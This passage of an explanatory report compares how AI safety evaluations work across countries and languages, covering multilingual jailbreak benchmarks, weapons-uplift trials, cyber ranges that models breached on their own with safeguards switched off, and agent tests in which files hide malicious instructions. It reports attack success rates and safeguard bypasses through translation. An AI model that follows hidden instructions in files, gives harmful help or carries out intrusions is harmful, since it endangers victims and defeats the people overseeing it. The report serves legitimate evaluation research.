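For *XL-SafetyBench*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) looked for country-specific harms, such as fraud involving *jeonse*, a Korean arrangement in which a tenant pays a large lump-sum deposit. Translating an American prompt would not produce this example.

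The benchmark has 5,500 test cases for the United States, France, Germany, Spain, South Korea, Japan, India, Indonesia, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. Each country is tested in only one language, which for India is Hindi, with 450 attack prompts and 100 tests of cultural awareness. The attack prompts cover crime, dangerous advice, hate, socioeconomic conflict and political misinformation, but not CBRN weapons. Half of the topics are the same for every country and half are country-specific. An AI model with web search proposed the country-specific topics, and two native speakers per country rated them and chose the final set.

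Choi and colleagues sort the answers to attack prompts into three main outcomes. The model may give harmful help, refuse because it detects the intent, or reply with something irrelevant or incoherent. Many benchmarks count both of the last two as safe.

Among ten frontier models, the average attack success rate ranged from 2.8 percent for Claude 4.5 Sonnet to 98.8 percent for Mistral Large 3. It was 47.1 percent for GPT-5.4 and 43.4 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The comparison may put newer OpenAI and Google models at a disadvantage, because the researchers kept only prompts that had already worked against one of three models, two from OpenAI and one from Google.

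Attacks succeeded least often in the American set (34.5 percent) and most often in the sets for the United Arab Emirates (57.0 percent) and South Korea (52.8 percent). The gap was most striking for Grok 4.20, on which attacks succeeded 3.1 percent of the time in the American set and at least 21 percent of the time in every other set.

These figures cannot separate the effect of country from the effect of language, as Choi and colleagues acknowledge. Arabic prompts about the Emirates might work better because they are in Arabic, because of their Emirati content, or because they are better attacks, since each country has its own prompts. Weaker general ability in some languages doesn't seem to be the main reason for the differences in safety. The models' average scores on a test of general knowledge were between 84 and 89 percent in all ten languages, and did not account for those differences.

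In the benchmark, attacks on country-specific topics succeeded 45.3 percent of the time, against 44.2 percent for topics shared by all countries. This gap probably understates the effect of local content, because the prompts on shared topics also mention local banks and apps. But it suggests that once a prompt has a local setting, making the crime unique to that country raises the attack's success rate only slightly.

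The other comparison comes from the tests of cultural awareness, each of which hides a local taboo inside an ordinary request. In a test from Türkiye, the user plans to throw away bread, which many people there consider disrespectful, and the model passes if it detects the taboo. On average, the frontier models passed 59.8 percent of the Korean tests and 37.7 percent of the Indian ones. For seven countries, Choi and colleagues asked the questions in both English and the local language. The overall averages were almost identical, and no country's score differed by more than 6.3 points between the two languages. The content therefore probably matters more than the language for this skill.

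Models recognized 83.2 percent of the taboos when asked about them directly, compared with 49.9 percent when the same taboos were details in longer requests. Recognizing a plan for an attack is very different from recognizing a taboo about bread, but a safeguard could fail in the same way if a model identifies a Korean facility as sensitive when asked directly but not when the facility's name appears in a long prompt.

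### Models that are safe because they don't understand

Choi and colleagues also tested 27 models built for particular countries. Several looked safe mainly because they failed to answer sensibly. Attacks on CroissantLLM, a small French model, succeeded only 8.0 percent of the time, but 62.9 percent of its replies were irrelevant or incoherent and 29.1 percent were refusals. Attacks on the Indian model Sarvam-105B succeeded more often, 34.7 percent of the time, but it refused in 63.7 percent of cases and almost never gave an irrelevant reply. Of the seven local models with attack success below 35 percent, four gave more irrelevant replies than refusals.

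The distinction matters when deciding whether a model is safe to release, because incomprehension protects people only until the developer improves the model's command of the language. In a possible example from *TukaBench*, Grok 4.3 gave fewer off-target replies than Grok 3 to locally written prompts in Amharic, and its rate of harmful answers rose from 13.1 to 18.4 percent. On average across the models and six African languages that Akinode and colleagues included, refusals were 15 points lower than in English but harmful answers were only about 1 point higher, with off-target replies making up the rest of the difference. These figures are approximate, since the AI judge agreed with the human majority only 65 percent of the time. *AfriGuard* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern in country-specific scenarios in ten African languages, where models often fail to help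 with unsafe requests because their command of the language is inadequate, not because they refuse.

The filters placed around a model can also perform worse in some languages. *UbuntuGuard* (Abdullahi, Mgonzo and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 15 models, eight of them specialized filters, could spot conversations that broke a chatbot's rules. AI models generated the rules and conversations from questions by 155 experts in six African countries, including health workers, lawyers and religious leaders. The study measured accuracy with F1, which falls when a model misses violations or raises false alarms. One filter, the 20-billion-parameter version of gpt-oss-safeguard, scored 97 out of 100 when both the rules and the conversations were in English. It scored 85 when only the conversations were in an African language and 78 when both were.

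Abdullahi and colleagues call the last condition "full localization", but the content is African in all three conditions. Only the language changes, through machine translation, so the drop in scores measures the effect of language, not setting. The high English scores show that a good filter still works in an African setting when it is given the local rules in English, although writing those rules takes local knowledge.

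All of these benchmarks test safeguards, and none measures uplift. ROK-FORTRESS comes closest because it grades what an answer contains, but it has no baseline. Its graders also counted an apparent military secret as harmful whether or not it was true, so an invented guard schedule for a Korean base would raise the risk score without helping an attacker. Changing the setting could even reduce both refusals and uplift. A model that doesn't recognize the name of an obscure Korean facility may answer questions about it freely but have no accurate information to give.

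### The coverage gap

*A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* concerns harms that benchmarks omit, whereas the comparisons so far have concerned known harms in new settings. Madhava Gaikwad, an independent researcher in Bengaluru, wrote it in response to studies in which automated attacks found more weaknesses than human testers at lower cost. Gaikwad accepts those results but not the conclusion that human testers are dispensable. Every benchmark begins with a list of harms that its developers chose, and searching that list faster cannot show what it omits. Gaikwad uses the term "threat-model coverage gap" for the difference between the people a threat model's developers had in mind and the people who use the system.

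Gaikwad supports the argument with precedents from other fields, where tests were sound for what they covered but missed problems outside that scope. For about two decades, academic cryptographers judged systems by their mathematics. In 1993 Ross Anderson surveyed fraud at bank machines and found that criminals had exploited faulty installations and careless procedures, and had almost never broken the mathematics. In medicine, the US Food and Drug Administration kept women who could become pregnant out of most early drug trials from 1977 to 1993, so data on doses and side effects came mostly from men. Manufacturers calibrated pulse oximeters, which estimate oxygen in the blood, mostly on people with light skin. A 2020 study found that the devices missed dangerously low oxygen nearly three times as often in Black patients as in white ones.

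The medical cases fit the argument for localization better than the banking case. Drug trials left out a group of people, much as an English benchmark leaves out Yoruba speakers. In the banking case, the cryptographers lacked knowledge of hardware and how banks work, which a colleague from another department could have supplied. That case supports recruiting testers from more professions but gives little reason to recruit them from more countries. The oximeter case also shows that documenting an error may not get it fixed, since researchers had documented the error by 2005 and nobody had fixed it.

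In Gaikwad's own experiment, the six-language test, Llama-3.1-8B gave unsafe answers only outside English. Most of these answers came from prompts that supply background material along with the request. Depending on the language, 12 to 24 percent of answers to those prompts were unsafe, compared with 2 to 8 percent for plain requests. Each language had only 25 prompts with background material, so the 24 percent for Yoruba is six answers, and no Yoruba speaker checked them.

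The experiment is weak evidence for the coverage gap because it translated an existing English list and added no new harms. If anything, it shows that automation can find failures in other languages once someone decides to test in those languages, since software did the translating and grading. *Jeonse* fraud is a better example of what Gaikwad means because it was missing from the English lists.

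To Gaikwad's credit, the paper names three results that would count against the thesis:

- An automated attacker limited to an English-centered list finds local harms outside the West as often as testers from those places do.
- The harms that English benchmarks miss turn out to be spread randomly across languages and legal systems.
- Incident reports show no bias by language or access, and developers absorb harms reported in other languages as quickly as those reported in English.

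Nobody has run the first test cleanly. *XL-SafetyBench* comes close because an AI model proposed the local topics, but the researchers had told the model to look for them, and native speakers made the final choice. On the second test, safety varies by language, but English is not always the safest. Gaikwad's model was safest in English, whereas most of the models in ROK-FORTRESS gave their most harmful answers in English.

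Third, the strongest reply to Gaikwad is that developers learn of failures after release and fix them. Some evidence supports this. In 2023, researchers got past GPT-4's safeguards 79 percent of the time by translating prompts into languages with little training text. Gaikwad's rate across five languages was 9 percent. The two figures come from different models and prompts, but the small language gaps that Lee and colleagues found in newer models suggest the same trend. Gaikwad answers that the main databases of AI incidents draw mostly on English-language news. Faster fixes therefore mainly help people whose problems already get reported.

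Both sides are probably right about different gaps. A developer who learns of one successful attack can translate it into fifty languages and train the model against every version, so later fixes should keep shrinking the language gap. Developers are less likely to think of a local threat that no one has reported in a language they read. For weapons that could kill many people, waiting for an incident defeats the purpose of testing, so evaluators need to know a country's suppliers, controls and likely targets before the model is released.

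## Biological and chemical weapons: local baselines and local access

Viruses grow under the same conditions in Lagos and London, and chemical reactions need the same ingredients in both. A technical question about either tests the same knowledge everywhere, so evaluators have little reason to write a different version for each country. But attackers in different places differ in what they can read, buy and do unnoticed.

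| What varies | What it affects | How an evaluator could find out |
|---|---|---|
| Technical information in languages the attacker reads | The baseline | Timed searches by people who read those languages |
| Access to materials and equipment | The chance that an attacker gets started | Regulators, customs officers and suppliers |
| Laboratory oversight | The chance that misuse of a real laboratory goes unnoticed | Inspectors and university safety officers |
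| Screening of DNA orders | The chance that a supplier refuses a dangerous order | National rules and suppliers' policies |
| Local expertise | The baseline, and how well people can use a model's advice | Universities and industry |

Some of these conditions depend on other countries. Companies that make DNA to order can check who the customer is and whether the requested sequence matches a dangerous organism. Countries have different rules on these checks, but an attacker may be able to order from abroad. An evaluator therefore needs to know both what a country's law requires and which suppliers ship there.

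### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. In both countries, an attacker who has the materials and a model's help succeeds 30 percent of the time. The countries differ in how often that attacker would succeed without the model and in how easy the materials are to get.

| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Success with the model, given materials | 30% | 30% |
| Success without the model, given materials | 20% | 5% |
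| Uplift, given materials | 10 points | 25 points |
| Chance of obtaining materials | 10% | 40% |
| Added risk per attempt | 1 point | 10 points |

The last row multiplies the two rows above it. If $m$ is the chance of obtaining materials, and $p_1$ and $p_0$ are the chances of success with and without the model, the added risk is:

$$\Delta R = m\,(p_1 - p_0)$$

The model adds ten times as much risk in Country B as in Country A. The lower baseline accounts for a factor of 2.5 and easier access for a factor of 4, so access matters more here. Without the model, the risk per attempt is 2 percent in both countries (10 percent of 20 percent in A, and 40 percent of 5 percent in B). With the model, it is 3 percent in A and 12 percent in B. Records of past plots could look alike in the two countries, in which case they would not help predict this difference.

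The result depends heavily on the assumption that the country with less information also has weaker controls. Swapping the access figures makes the added risk 4 points in A and 2.5 in B, so A becomes the greater worry. The example also assumes that the model helps equally well in both places. If poor equipment in B limited assisted success to 10 percent, uplift there would be 5 points and the added risk 2.

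A third assumption is that the model doesn't help anyone obtain materials. If it raised the chance of obtaining them in A from 10 to 20 percent, the added risk there would be 4 percentage points instead of 1. Finally, the figures are per attempt, so if A had ten times as many attempts as B, the model would add the same total risk in both.

### What the human studies found

The best evidence on uplift comes from studies that give some people AI models and others only the internet. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) is one such study, by researchers at the data company Scale AI, the biosecurity group SecureBio and two universities. They recruited 57 people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments. Ten had backgrounds outside science and engineering, such as English, film and psychology, and answered written questions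 over two months, alternating between tasks with and without AI. The other 47 had technical backgrounds and could program, and each typically did one coding task, either with or without AI. Without AI, participants could search the web but had to avoid Google's AI summaries.

Accuracy averaged about 5 percent without AI and over 17 percent with it, an increase by a factor of about 3.5. The researchers' figure of 4.16 times more accurate is an odds ratio. Novices with AI beat experts who had only the internet on three of the four tests that allowed the comparison. The models alone often scored higher than novices using them. Almost 90 percent of participants with AI reported no difficulty getting past safeguards.

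These were all tasks done at a computer. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, by Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) at the research group Active Site, reports a randomized trial in a real laboratory. The researchers recruited 153 people from the Boston area, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks of relevant hands-on experience. Participants needed enough English to follow technical and safety instructions. They worked for up to 39 four-hour sessions on harmless tasks that stand in for the steps of building a virus. Both groups could use the internet, but one had AI blocked and the other could use the leading models of mid-2025 with their safety filters off.

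Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 percent) completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). In the AI group, 68.8 percent succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3 percent of the other group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group also got further through the intermediate steps. In an analysis added after the trial, the researchers pooled the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

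The trial doesn't show that AI was useless, because so few people finished that it could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had designed it for completion rates of about 19 percent without AI and 40 percent with it. The models it tested are also well over a year old.

Other trials have been much smaller, including two from 2025 that Gupta and colleagues list in their review of earlier work. A laboratory pilot, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, had five people in each group, and its results tended to favor the AI group. Anthropic's planning trial had eight to ten people per group, and those using Claude Opus 4 scored 2.53 times as high as those without it.

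The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, describes a trial in which 20 participants had to plan how to reconstruct a virus that could serve as a weapon. Reflection wanted to know whether its Beam model would help novices more than Kimi K3, a competitor's model. It found no significant difference and concluded that neither model gives novices material uplift, but a trial this small, with one extreme outlier, can't rule out such uplift.

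The written and laboratory results measure different things, so they don't contradict each other. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, advises against comparing uplift figures across such studies and recommends measuring separately how much AI helps people find information, plan an experiment, solve problems, do the physical work and recover from failure. Measuring these separately would also help with localization, since a person's language probably affects the search for information more than it affects the physical work.

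### Would these results hold in other countries?

Neither large study compared participants by country or language. Hong and colleagues required English, and the Scale study's participant list for its written tests gives degrees but not languages. There is no direct evidence that uplift would be larger or smaller in, say, Indonesia, but some results suggest where it could differ.

On the hardest tasks, having less information can't lower the baseline much because it is already close to zero. Novices in the Scale study averaged about 5 percent with the whole English-language web available. People who could find nothing useful in their own language would score at most 5 points lower. If they did as well with AI as the original participants, their uplift would be about 17 points instead of 12. Baselines can differ by 15 points, as in the worked example, only on tasks that people sometimes manage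 without AI, such as growing cells, which had a baseline of 55 percent in the Boston trial.

One result from the Scale study suggests that the baseline may depend heavily on finding the right source. In a long virology exercise, the researchers gave every participant the key scientific paper. The exercise was the only one of the eight tests in which AI brought no improvement, with average scores of 0.53 with AI and 0.58 without. The researchers suspect that providing the paper removed the part of the work where AI helps most. That would be consistent with the idea that people with poor access to technical literature gain more from a model. But the exercise involved only about 15 people, and their instructions accidentally left out a required part of the task.

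In the laboratory trial, both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. Viewers can learn some equipment handling from a video without understanding the narration. The baseline for physical skills may therefore differ less between languages than a count of technical articles would suggest, though nobody has tested this.

Access is easier to separate from the rest. Hong and colleagues gave participants a fully equipped laboratory and a list of available supplies, so the trial did not test whether they could obtain materials or set up a workspace. In the worked example's terms, it estimated $p_1$ and $p_0$ but not $m$. An institute in another country could combine estimates from such a trial with its own figure for access. This would cost less than a new trial, but it would be less accurate if people with improvised equipment need a different kind of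 help than people in a good laboratory do.

Repeating the trial in each country is hardly practical. If 6.6 percent of people succeed without AI, a standard calculation shows that a trial would need roughly 300 people per group to have a good chance of detecting a doubling of that rate. Comparing uplift between two countries would require many more participants. Amazon's study recorded registrants' citizenship, so if enough of its 527 participants came from outside the United States, its data might allow a first comparison at no extra cost.

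### The Threshold Exceedance Criteria

Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights developed their Threshold Exceedance Criteria so that different uplift studies could use the same definitions. The framework has three parts. The first defines who counts as a non-expert, and the second defines which weapons and steps of an attack a study must cover. The third sets tests for the model's effect, and a study finds uplift overall only if the model exceeds the threshold on all of them. Gupta and colleagues reported these results for biological and chemical weapons:

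| Test | Threshold | Biological | Chemical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Material uplift: plans made with the model get better grades than plans made without it | A significant gain of at least 10% of the grading scale, both for new plans and for revised ones | Not met | Not met |
| Expert-level instruction: share rated as good as an expert's teaching | 10% | 19% | 69% |
| Practical instruction: share of plans for which the model gave technical guidance | 70% | 96% | 98% |
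| Estimated chance that the attacker delivers the weapon | 26% biological, 55% chemical | 7% | 11% |
| Estimated chance of mass casualties | 4% biological, 3% chemical | 2.6% | 11% |

The thresholds in the last two rows come from a database of past plots. Of 89 biological plots, 23, or 26 percent, led to the use of an agent. None caused 100 casualties, so the researchers used the four that caused at least ten. Few institutes would have enough cases to calculate thresholds for their own country.

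These last two tests also have no control group of plans written without the model, and such plans might pass as well. The chemical plans exceeded the threshold for mass casualties even though the study found no material uplift from the model in that domain. This may mean only that experts' estimates for a written plan are higher than the historical rate.

Several details of the scenarios depend on place. In the biological, chemical and radiological scenarios, a lone attacker with $7,500 targets a public event. The attacker is an "incel", a member of an online subculture of men who blame women for their lack of sexual partners. The subculture is best known for attacks in the United States and Canada. The ideology may have little effect on the technical plan, but the budget could matter a good deal because prices differ between countries.

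The grading method would allow partial localization. Graders score each step as if all earlier steps had succeeded, so a poor plan for obtaining materials doesn't lower the score for production. A local institute could write new scenarios for the steps that depend on suppliers and police, while keeping the technical steps unchanged.

However, the framework's rule for combining scores would hide some local differences. Technical and operational experts each estimate the chance of delivery, and the framework uses the lower of the two groups' averages. For biological weapons, the technical experts' average was 7 percent and the operational experts' was 25 percent. If operational experts in a country with weak policing raised their estimate to 40 percent, the result would still be 7 percent. An institute that cares about such differences should report both averages.

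### Baselines in the attacker's language

The Frontier Model Forum proposes building baselines from web searches and reference works in the attacker's language. The proposal is a direction for future work, without a procedure or results. The Forum also wants evaluators to publish a data sheet with each test, stating its baseline and cultural assumptions.

A simple study would give the same harmless technical questions to people with similar education who read different languages, and let them search the web without AI. The difference in their scores would estimate how much the baseline varies by language. The evaluators would have to decide whether to allow machine translation. Banning it would exaggerate the difference, because a real attacker can translate a web page in seconds. Allowing it would narrow the difference and might remove much of the reason for measuring the baselines separately.

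Freely downloadable AI models may have a similar effect. Once people in most countries can run a capable model that works in their language, a developer would assess how much its new model adds to that one. Reflection's comparison with Kimi K3 is an early example of this approach. Developers could use the same baseline model in every country, although its quality would still vary by language and not everyone has the hardware to run it.

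Staffing is another obstacle. The Forum points out that each language needs people who are both fluent and expert in the weapons concerned, and few people are both. Switzerland shows one way to bring in national expertise. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) describes manual safety tests of a Swiss model in English, German, French, Italian and Serbian. The developers included Serbian because many people in Switzerland speak it and it has less training text. They also gave Spiez Laboratory, a federal institute, early access to evaluate CBRN and explosives capabilities. Such a laboratory already has weapons experts who know the country's controls, so it could estimate local access without running a human trial.

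Separate baselines are most likely to be worth the effort for moderately difficult tasks and for people with enough training to use the technical literature they find.

### Aum Shinrikyo and the Gujarat case

Real plots outside the United States can help show whether regional attackers differ in ways that an evaluation would detect. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious group, released the nerve agent sarin in Matsumoto in 1994 and on the Tokyo subway in 1995, killing about 20 people and injuring thousands. The group had trained scientists, ample money and its own production site. It also tried to make biological weapons but failed.

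Aum's attackers had scientific training, unlike the novices in most uplift studies. Amazon's framework excludes people with completed degrees in the relevant science because they "already possess sufficient knowledge to plan or execute CBRN attacks". Aum's failure to make biological weapons work despite its members' training is evidence against that claim. Gupta and colleagues add that including such people would inflate the measured effect, but evaluators can avoid this simply by comparing experts who have the model with equally trained experts who don't.

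The essay *LLMs didn't help novices build viruses* argues that uplift to experts will come before uplift to novices and matters more. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* recommends reporting uplift separately by level of expertise. It suggests that well-resourced groups may gain less relative to their existing abilities, but that even a small gain could matter more in their hands.

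Some of Aum's advantages came from its local setting. Its status as a religious corporation made the police cautious about investigating it, and Japan had no law specifically against making sarin until after the Tokyo attack. These conditions would affect estimates of access and the chance of arrest, but not a test of what a model knows about chemistry.

The second case comes from India, where the Anti-Terrorist Squad in the state of Gujarat arrested a doctor from Hyderabad and two other men in November 2025 on suspicion of planning an attack with ricin, a poison from the castor plant. Soon after the arrests, ThePrint's *Deadly recipe, unfinished plan* (2025) reported that investigators still didn't know how pure the substance was or what the target would have been. The National Investigation Agency took over the case in January 2026 and alleges that the doctor had turned a home into a secret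 laboratory, according to Punjab Kesari's *NIA charges three in ISIS-linked bioterror plot*. News On AIR's *NIA chargesheets doctor, 2 others in ISIS-linked bio-terror plot* (2026) reports that in May the agency charged all three with plotting to poison people in public places under the direction of Islamic State handlers abroad. These allegations have not been proven in court.

If the allegations are true, a Telugu-language baseline, based on the main language of Hyderabad, would have described this attacker poorly. The doctor had earned a medical degree in China, according to DT Next's *Gujarat ATS unravels Ricin poison terror plot, arrests 'doctor' and two others*, and doctors in India work largely in English. The handlers' group was another source of information. ThePrint describes poisons such as ricin as commonplace in the literature of Islamic State Khorasan Province, the branch to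 which the police linked the men. A control group with only a search engine would have neither that literature nor a handler to consult.

The doctor would also probably be too qualified for Amazon's biological study. Reflection's trial covered a single virus, and its result might not apply to a toxin such as ricin. Access to castor, the raw material for ricin, doesn't set India apart. India is the largest grower, but the plant is common in many countries, and ricin cases have also reached courts in the United States and Germany.

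Two cases can't show what attackers in a region are usually like, especially since one is famous because it succeeded and the other is known because police intervened. But in both, the attackers differed from the standard novice mainly in training, outside support and choice of weapon, and evaluators could test for all of these in English. An Indian institute designing a test around the Gujarat case would do better to start by recruiting doctors than by translating the questions.

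## Cyberattacks and fraud: shared software, local targets

People trying to break into computer networks mostly face software used worldwide, whereas people trying to build weapons need suppliers, which differ from country to country. Offices in Nairobi and Manchester use the same versions of Windows, and a few manufacturers make much of their network equipment. A flaw in one of these products exists wherever the product is used, and one repair can fix it everywhere. In remarks prepared for November 2026, Richard Horne, head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), described large suppliers fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update. *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that the Linux kernel project, which maintains the core of a widely used operating system, had fixed over a thousand in a month.

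Fraud is different because its target is a person, who speaks a particular language and pays through particular banks or apps.

### The Zero Energy result

The current measure of cyber ability is Zero Energy, a simulated company network, or cyber range, built by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI's earlier range, "The Last Ones", imitated a small, weakly defended company and included a route planted for models to find. In April 2026, AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. Zero Energy has stronger protections and no planted route, but AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported on December 1 that two OpenAI models had taken control of its target without human help.

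AISI spent five months on the range and worked with the American security company SpecterOps, and the NCSC reviewed the security design. The imaginary company does sensitive commercial research. The models started with a connection to the network but no login details, and had to gain administrative control of the research part. AISI gave them no guidance beyond that goal, according to Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*. The run counts come from Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*.

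| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | Not applicable | Not applicable |

The model succeeded in all twelve runs, but its true success rate could be lower than 100 percent. A model that succeeds 78 percent of the time would do as well about one time in twenty. The improvement over the older GPT-5.6 Sol, which failed every time, is still far too large to be luck.

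Several features of the test made it easier than a real attack. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and the network had automated protection but nobody watching for intruders. A setup error also gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. Other features could have made the test harder. Zero Energy had no forgotten old machines or employees who make mistakes, as real companies do. It also ran entirely on its own machines, whereas most organizations now rely partly on cloud services. The result therefore can't be converted into a success rate against real companies, in Britain or anywhere else.

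A second test suggests the ability isn't limited to one range. Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, set challenges on real software and hardware, which it describes in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 63 percent of the easy challenges and 39 percent of the hard ones, compared with 14 and 17 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any challenge in the top category.

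### What the result means for other countries

Very little in Zero Energy is specific to Britain. Its main software is sold worldwide, its company is fictional, and graders can check success without making judgments about local law or culture. An institute in Jakarta or Nairobi can therefore treat the result as evidence about local networks that run similar software. It would gain little by building its own version, which would also be expensive to make and keep isolated. Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security evaluations over the summer of 2026.

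AISI did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker. But when a model carries out the whole attack, the attacker's own skill has less effect on the outcome. Suppose, hypothetically, that a model succeeds 80 percent of the time for anyone who can run it. The uplift is 79 points for a person who would succeed 1 percent of the time alone, and 75 points for one who would succeed 5 percent of the time. The local baseline hardly changes the uplift for unskilled attackers, whereas it could change it a good deal for moderately difficult biology tasks. For a skilled group that already succeeds 60 percent of the time, uplift falls to 20 points, but such groups exist in many countries.

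Money is also a weak barrier. The median GPT-6.2 Astra run cost under $1,000, which is the lowest of Zhang's financial tiers for attackers. That figure covers only the use of the model, and an attacker would first have to get past the safeguards that AISI had switched off. Attackers can also avoid a company's safeguards by downloading an open-weight model and modifying it. In 2026 AISI found that two such models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. AISI cautioned that this gap does not predict whether open-weight models will match the more recent jumps in ability. If they do, anyone with suitable hardware, in any country, will have those abilities, and no company will be able to withdraw them.

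### What differs between countries

Many countries have tax, hospital or government systems that few people elsewhere use. A model that finds flaws in well-known products can probably find them in these systems too, since much of the skill is general. But it is less likely that anyone has already found and fixed the flaws in local systems, and a small supplier with one national customer may not have the staff to fix hundreds of flaws at once. An institute could give a model an isolated copy of such a system to see which flaws it finds, and the supplier could then fix them. A foreign institute is unlikely to run this test on another country's software.

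Power stations and water plants in different countries buy equipment from some of the same manufacturers, but they arrange it differently and keep it for decades. AISI has one industrial range, "Cooling Tower". *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a newer version of Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, in 3 of 10 attempts, and that the same version completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10. With so few attempts, the difference could be chance, and both results are older than the Astra models. A grid operator can take the results as a warning that models can attack industrial systems, but they don't show how well its own plants would withstand an attack.

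The strength of defenders may vary most. *AI safety needs Southeast Asia's expertise and engagement* (Ee and Kraprayoon, 2025) points out that many Southeast Asian countries have fewer cybersecurity resources than North America and Europe. Zero Energy had no defenders responding to alerts, so in that respect it is closer to an organization that can't afford a security team than to a large bank. Staff who check alerts every few hours would have several chances to interrupt a typical 15-hour run, while staff who work only on weekdays could miss the whole attack.

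An institute could account for local differences in response time by running the same range with simulated defenders who respond after an hour, a day or a week, then publishing a success rate for each. Each government could use the rate for the response time closest to its own country's. This would cost much less than a separate range for each country, and the scores would remain comparable.

Language probably matters little in an autonomous attack on a network, because the attacker can translate a few sentences stating the goal, and the same commands work everywhere. It matters more in fraud, because the victim has to read or hear the message. A model that writes unconvincing Thai is less useful against Thai victims, however good its English is. Payment systems matter too. Many people in Kenya pay by phone through M-Pesa, so a test based on an American bank may miss the steps that a local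 scammer would need help with.

### The Network's test of agents for fraud and data leaks

The Network's third joint exercise, published in July 2025, tested AI agents, models that can use tools such as email or web search to complete a task. Singapore led one strand, on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the UK led the other, on cyberattacks (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026, *International Joint Testing Exercise*).

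For fraud and leaks, the participants used 156 tasks in each of nine languages: English, Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Korean, Mandarin, Swahili and Telugu. They drew most of the tasks from public English benchmarks and translated them, along with the simulated tools. In some tasks the user openly wanted to do harm, and in others the user was innocent but a file or web page contained a hidden malicious instruction. A third group was harmless but easy to handle carelessly, such as posting a set of messages, one of which contained a password.

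Model A, a larger closed model, passed about 46 percent of tasks on average, ranging from 33 to 57 percent across languages. Model B, a smaller open-weight model, averaged about 23 percent, ranging from 14 to 35 percent. These rates are well below those in the Network's earlier chat-based exercise, but that exercise used different models and tasks.

An agent could fail a task without doing harm. On malicious requests, it passed only if it refused outright. Refusing an innocent request counted as a failure, and on the easily mishandled tasks an agent could also fail because it couldn't operate the tools. In English, technical failures affected about 30 percent of harmless tasks. Low pass rates therefore reflect both weak safeguards and weak ability, and a more capable agent could score better without being more careful.

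There was no consistent pattern by language. The models did slightly better in English overall, passing about 40 percent of tasks, but this was because of Model A. Model B passed 24.4 percent of the English tasks and did better in at least one other language. With 156 tasks and a single run, chance could move a pass rate near 46 percent by about eight points in either direction. Chance is unlikely to explain the 24-point spread between Model A's best and worst languages, but translation mistakes could account for part of it. When a translator changed a name in the task but not in the matching tool, the tool sometimes stopped working.

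The Canadian institute's analysis of Farsi shows that the two kinds of failure can have opposite effects on safety. On fraud tasks, pass rates in Farsi were 17 points lower than in English for Model A and 15 points lower for Model B. But when the agents complied with a harmful request, they often completed it in English and only partly completed it in Farsi, because they had more trouble using the tools. The Canadian analysts therefore expect models to become less safe in Farsi as their Farsi improves.

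AI judges were less reliable here than in the chat-based exercise. One judge disagreed with human graders in about 23 percent of cases on average and the other in about 28 percent, according to AISI's *International joint testing exercise*. Across languages, the rates ranged from 15 to 36 percent for the first judge and from 23 to 41 percent for the second. The worst results were mostly in Telugu, Hindi and Swahili. The judges were usually too lenient, and in one case they classified a request to move money out of stolen accounts as harmless. In Mandarin, however, both were stricter than the humans, so evaluators can't apply the same correction to every language.

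Kenyan participants wrote ten new fraud tasks and accompanying tools, on topics including phishing (messages that trick people into revealing information) and impersonation. This shows that an institute can add its own material to a common test and still run the rest. But Seah and colleagues' main results combine the new tasks with the other fraud tasks, and their list of datasets doesn't indicate whether the new tasks have a Kenyan setting. Ten tasks would also be too few for a useful separate score, since the margin of error on a 50 percent pass rate would be about 30 percentage points.

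Most of the other tasks kept their original settings. The participants adapted names and places only in some cases, and one task involved applying for an American Social Security number. The exercise therefore mainly tests language. It also shows whether agents agree to take part in fraud, but not whether a real person would fall for it, so it doesn't measure uplift.

### The cyber strand did not vary the language

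The UK, Australia and the EU's AI Office ran the cyber tests on two openly available models, E and F. Participants from Kenya, Canada and South Korea helped analyze the results. The tests came from two public benchmarks, Cybench, which has 40 professional-level tasks, and Intercode, which has 79 mostly easier ones. Each task is a puzzle in which the agent has to find a hidden piece of text. The evaluators gave each model ten attempts per task, then changed one condition at a time to see which conditions affected the score.

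| Condition | Finding |
|---|---|
| Choice of benchmark | The largest effect; both models did much worse on Cybench |
| Randomness of the model's answers | More randomness lowered one model's score |
| Limit on text processed | Doubling it from 2.5 to 5 million tokens (pieces of words) made almost no difference |
| Number of attempts | More than five added little certainty |
| Wording of instructions | No significant effect |
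| Removing one tool | No significant effect |

The strand does not vary language, so it provides no evidence about whether cyber ability depends on it. A follow-up test could give the same agent the same tasks with instructions in English and in another language, for example Korean. The difference would probably be small, for the reasons above, but the test would be easy to run and could answer the question.

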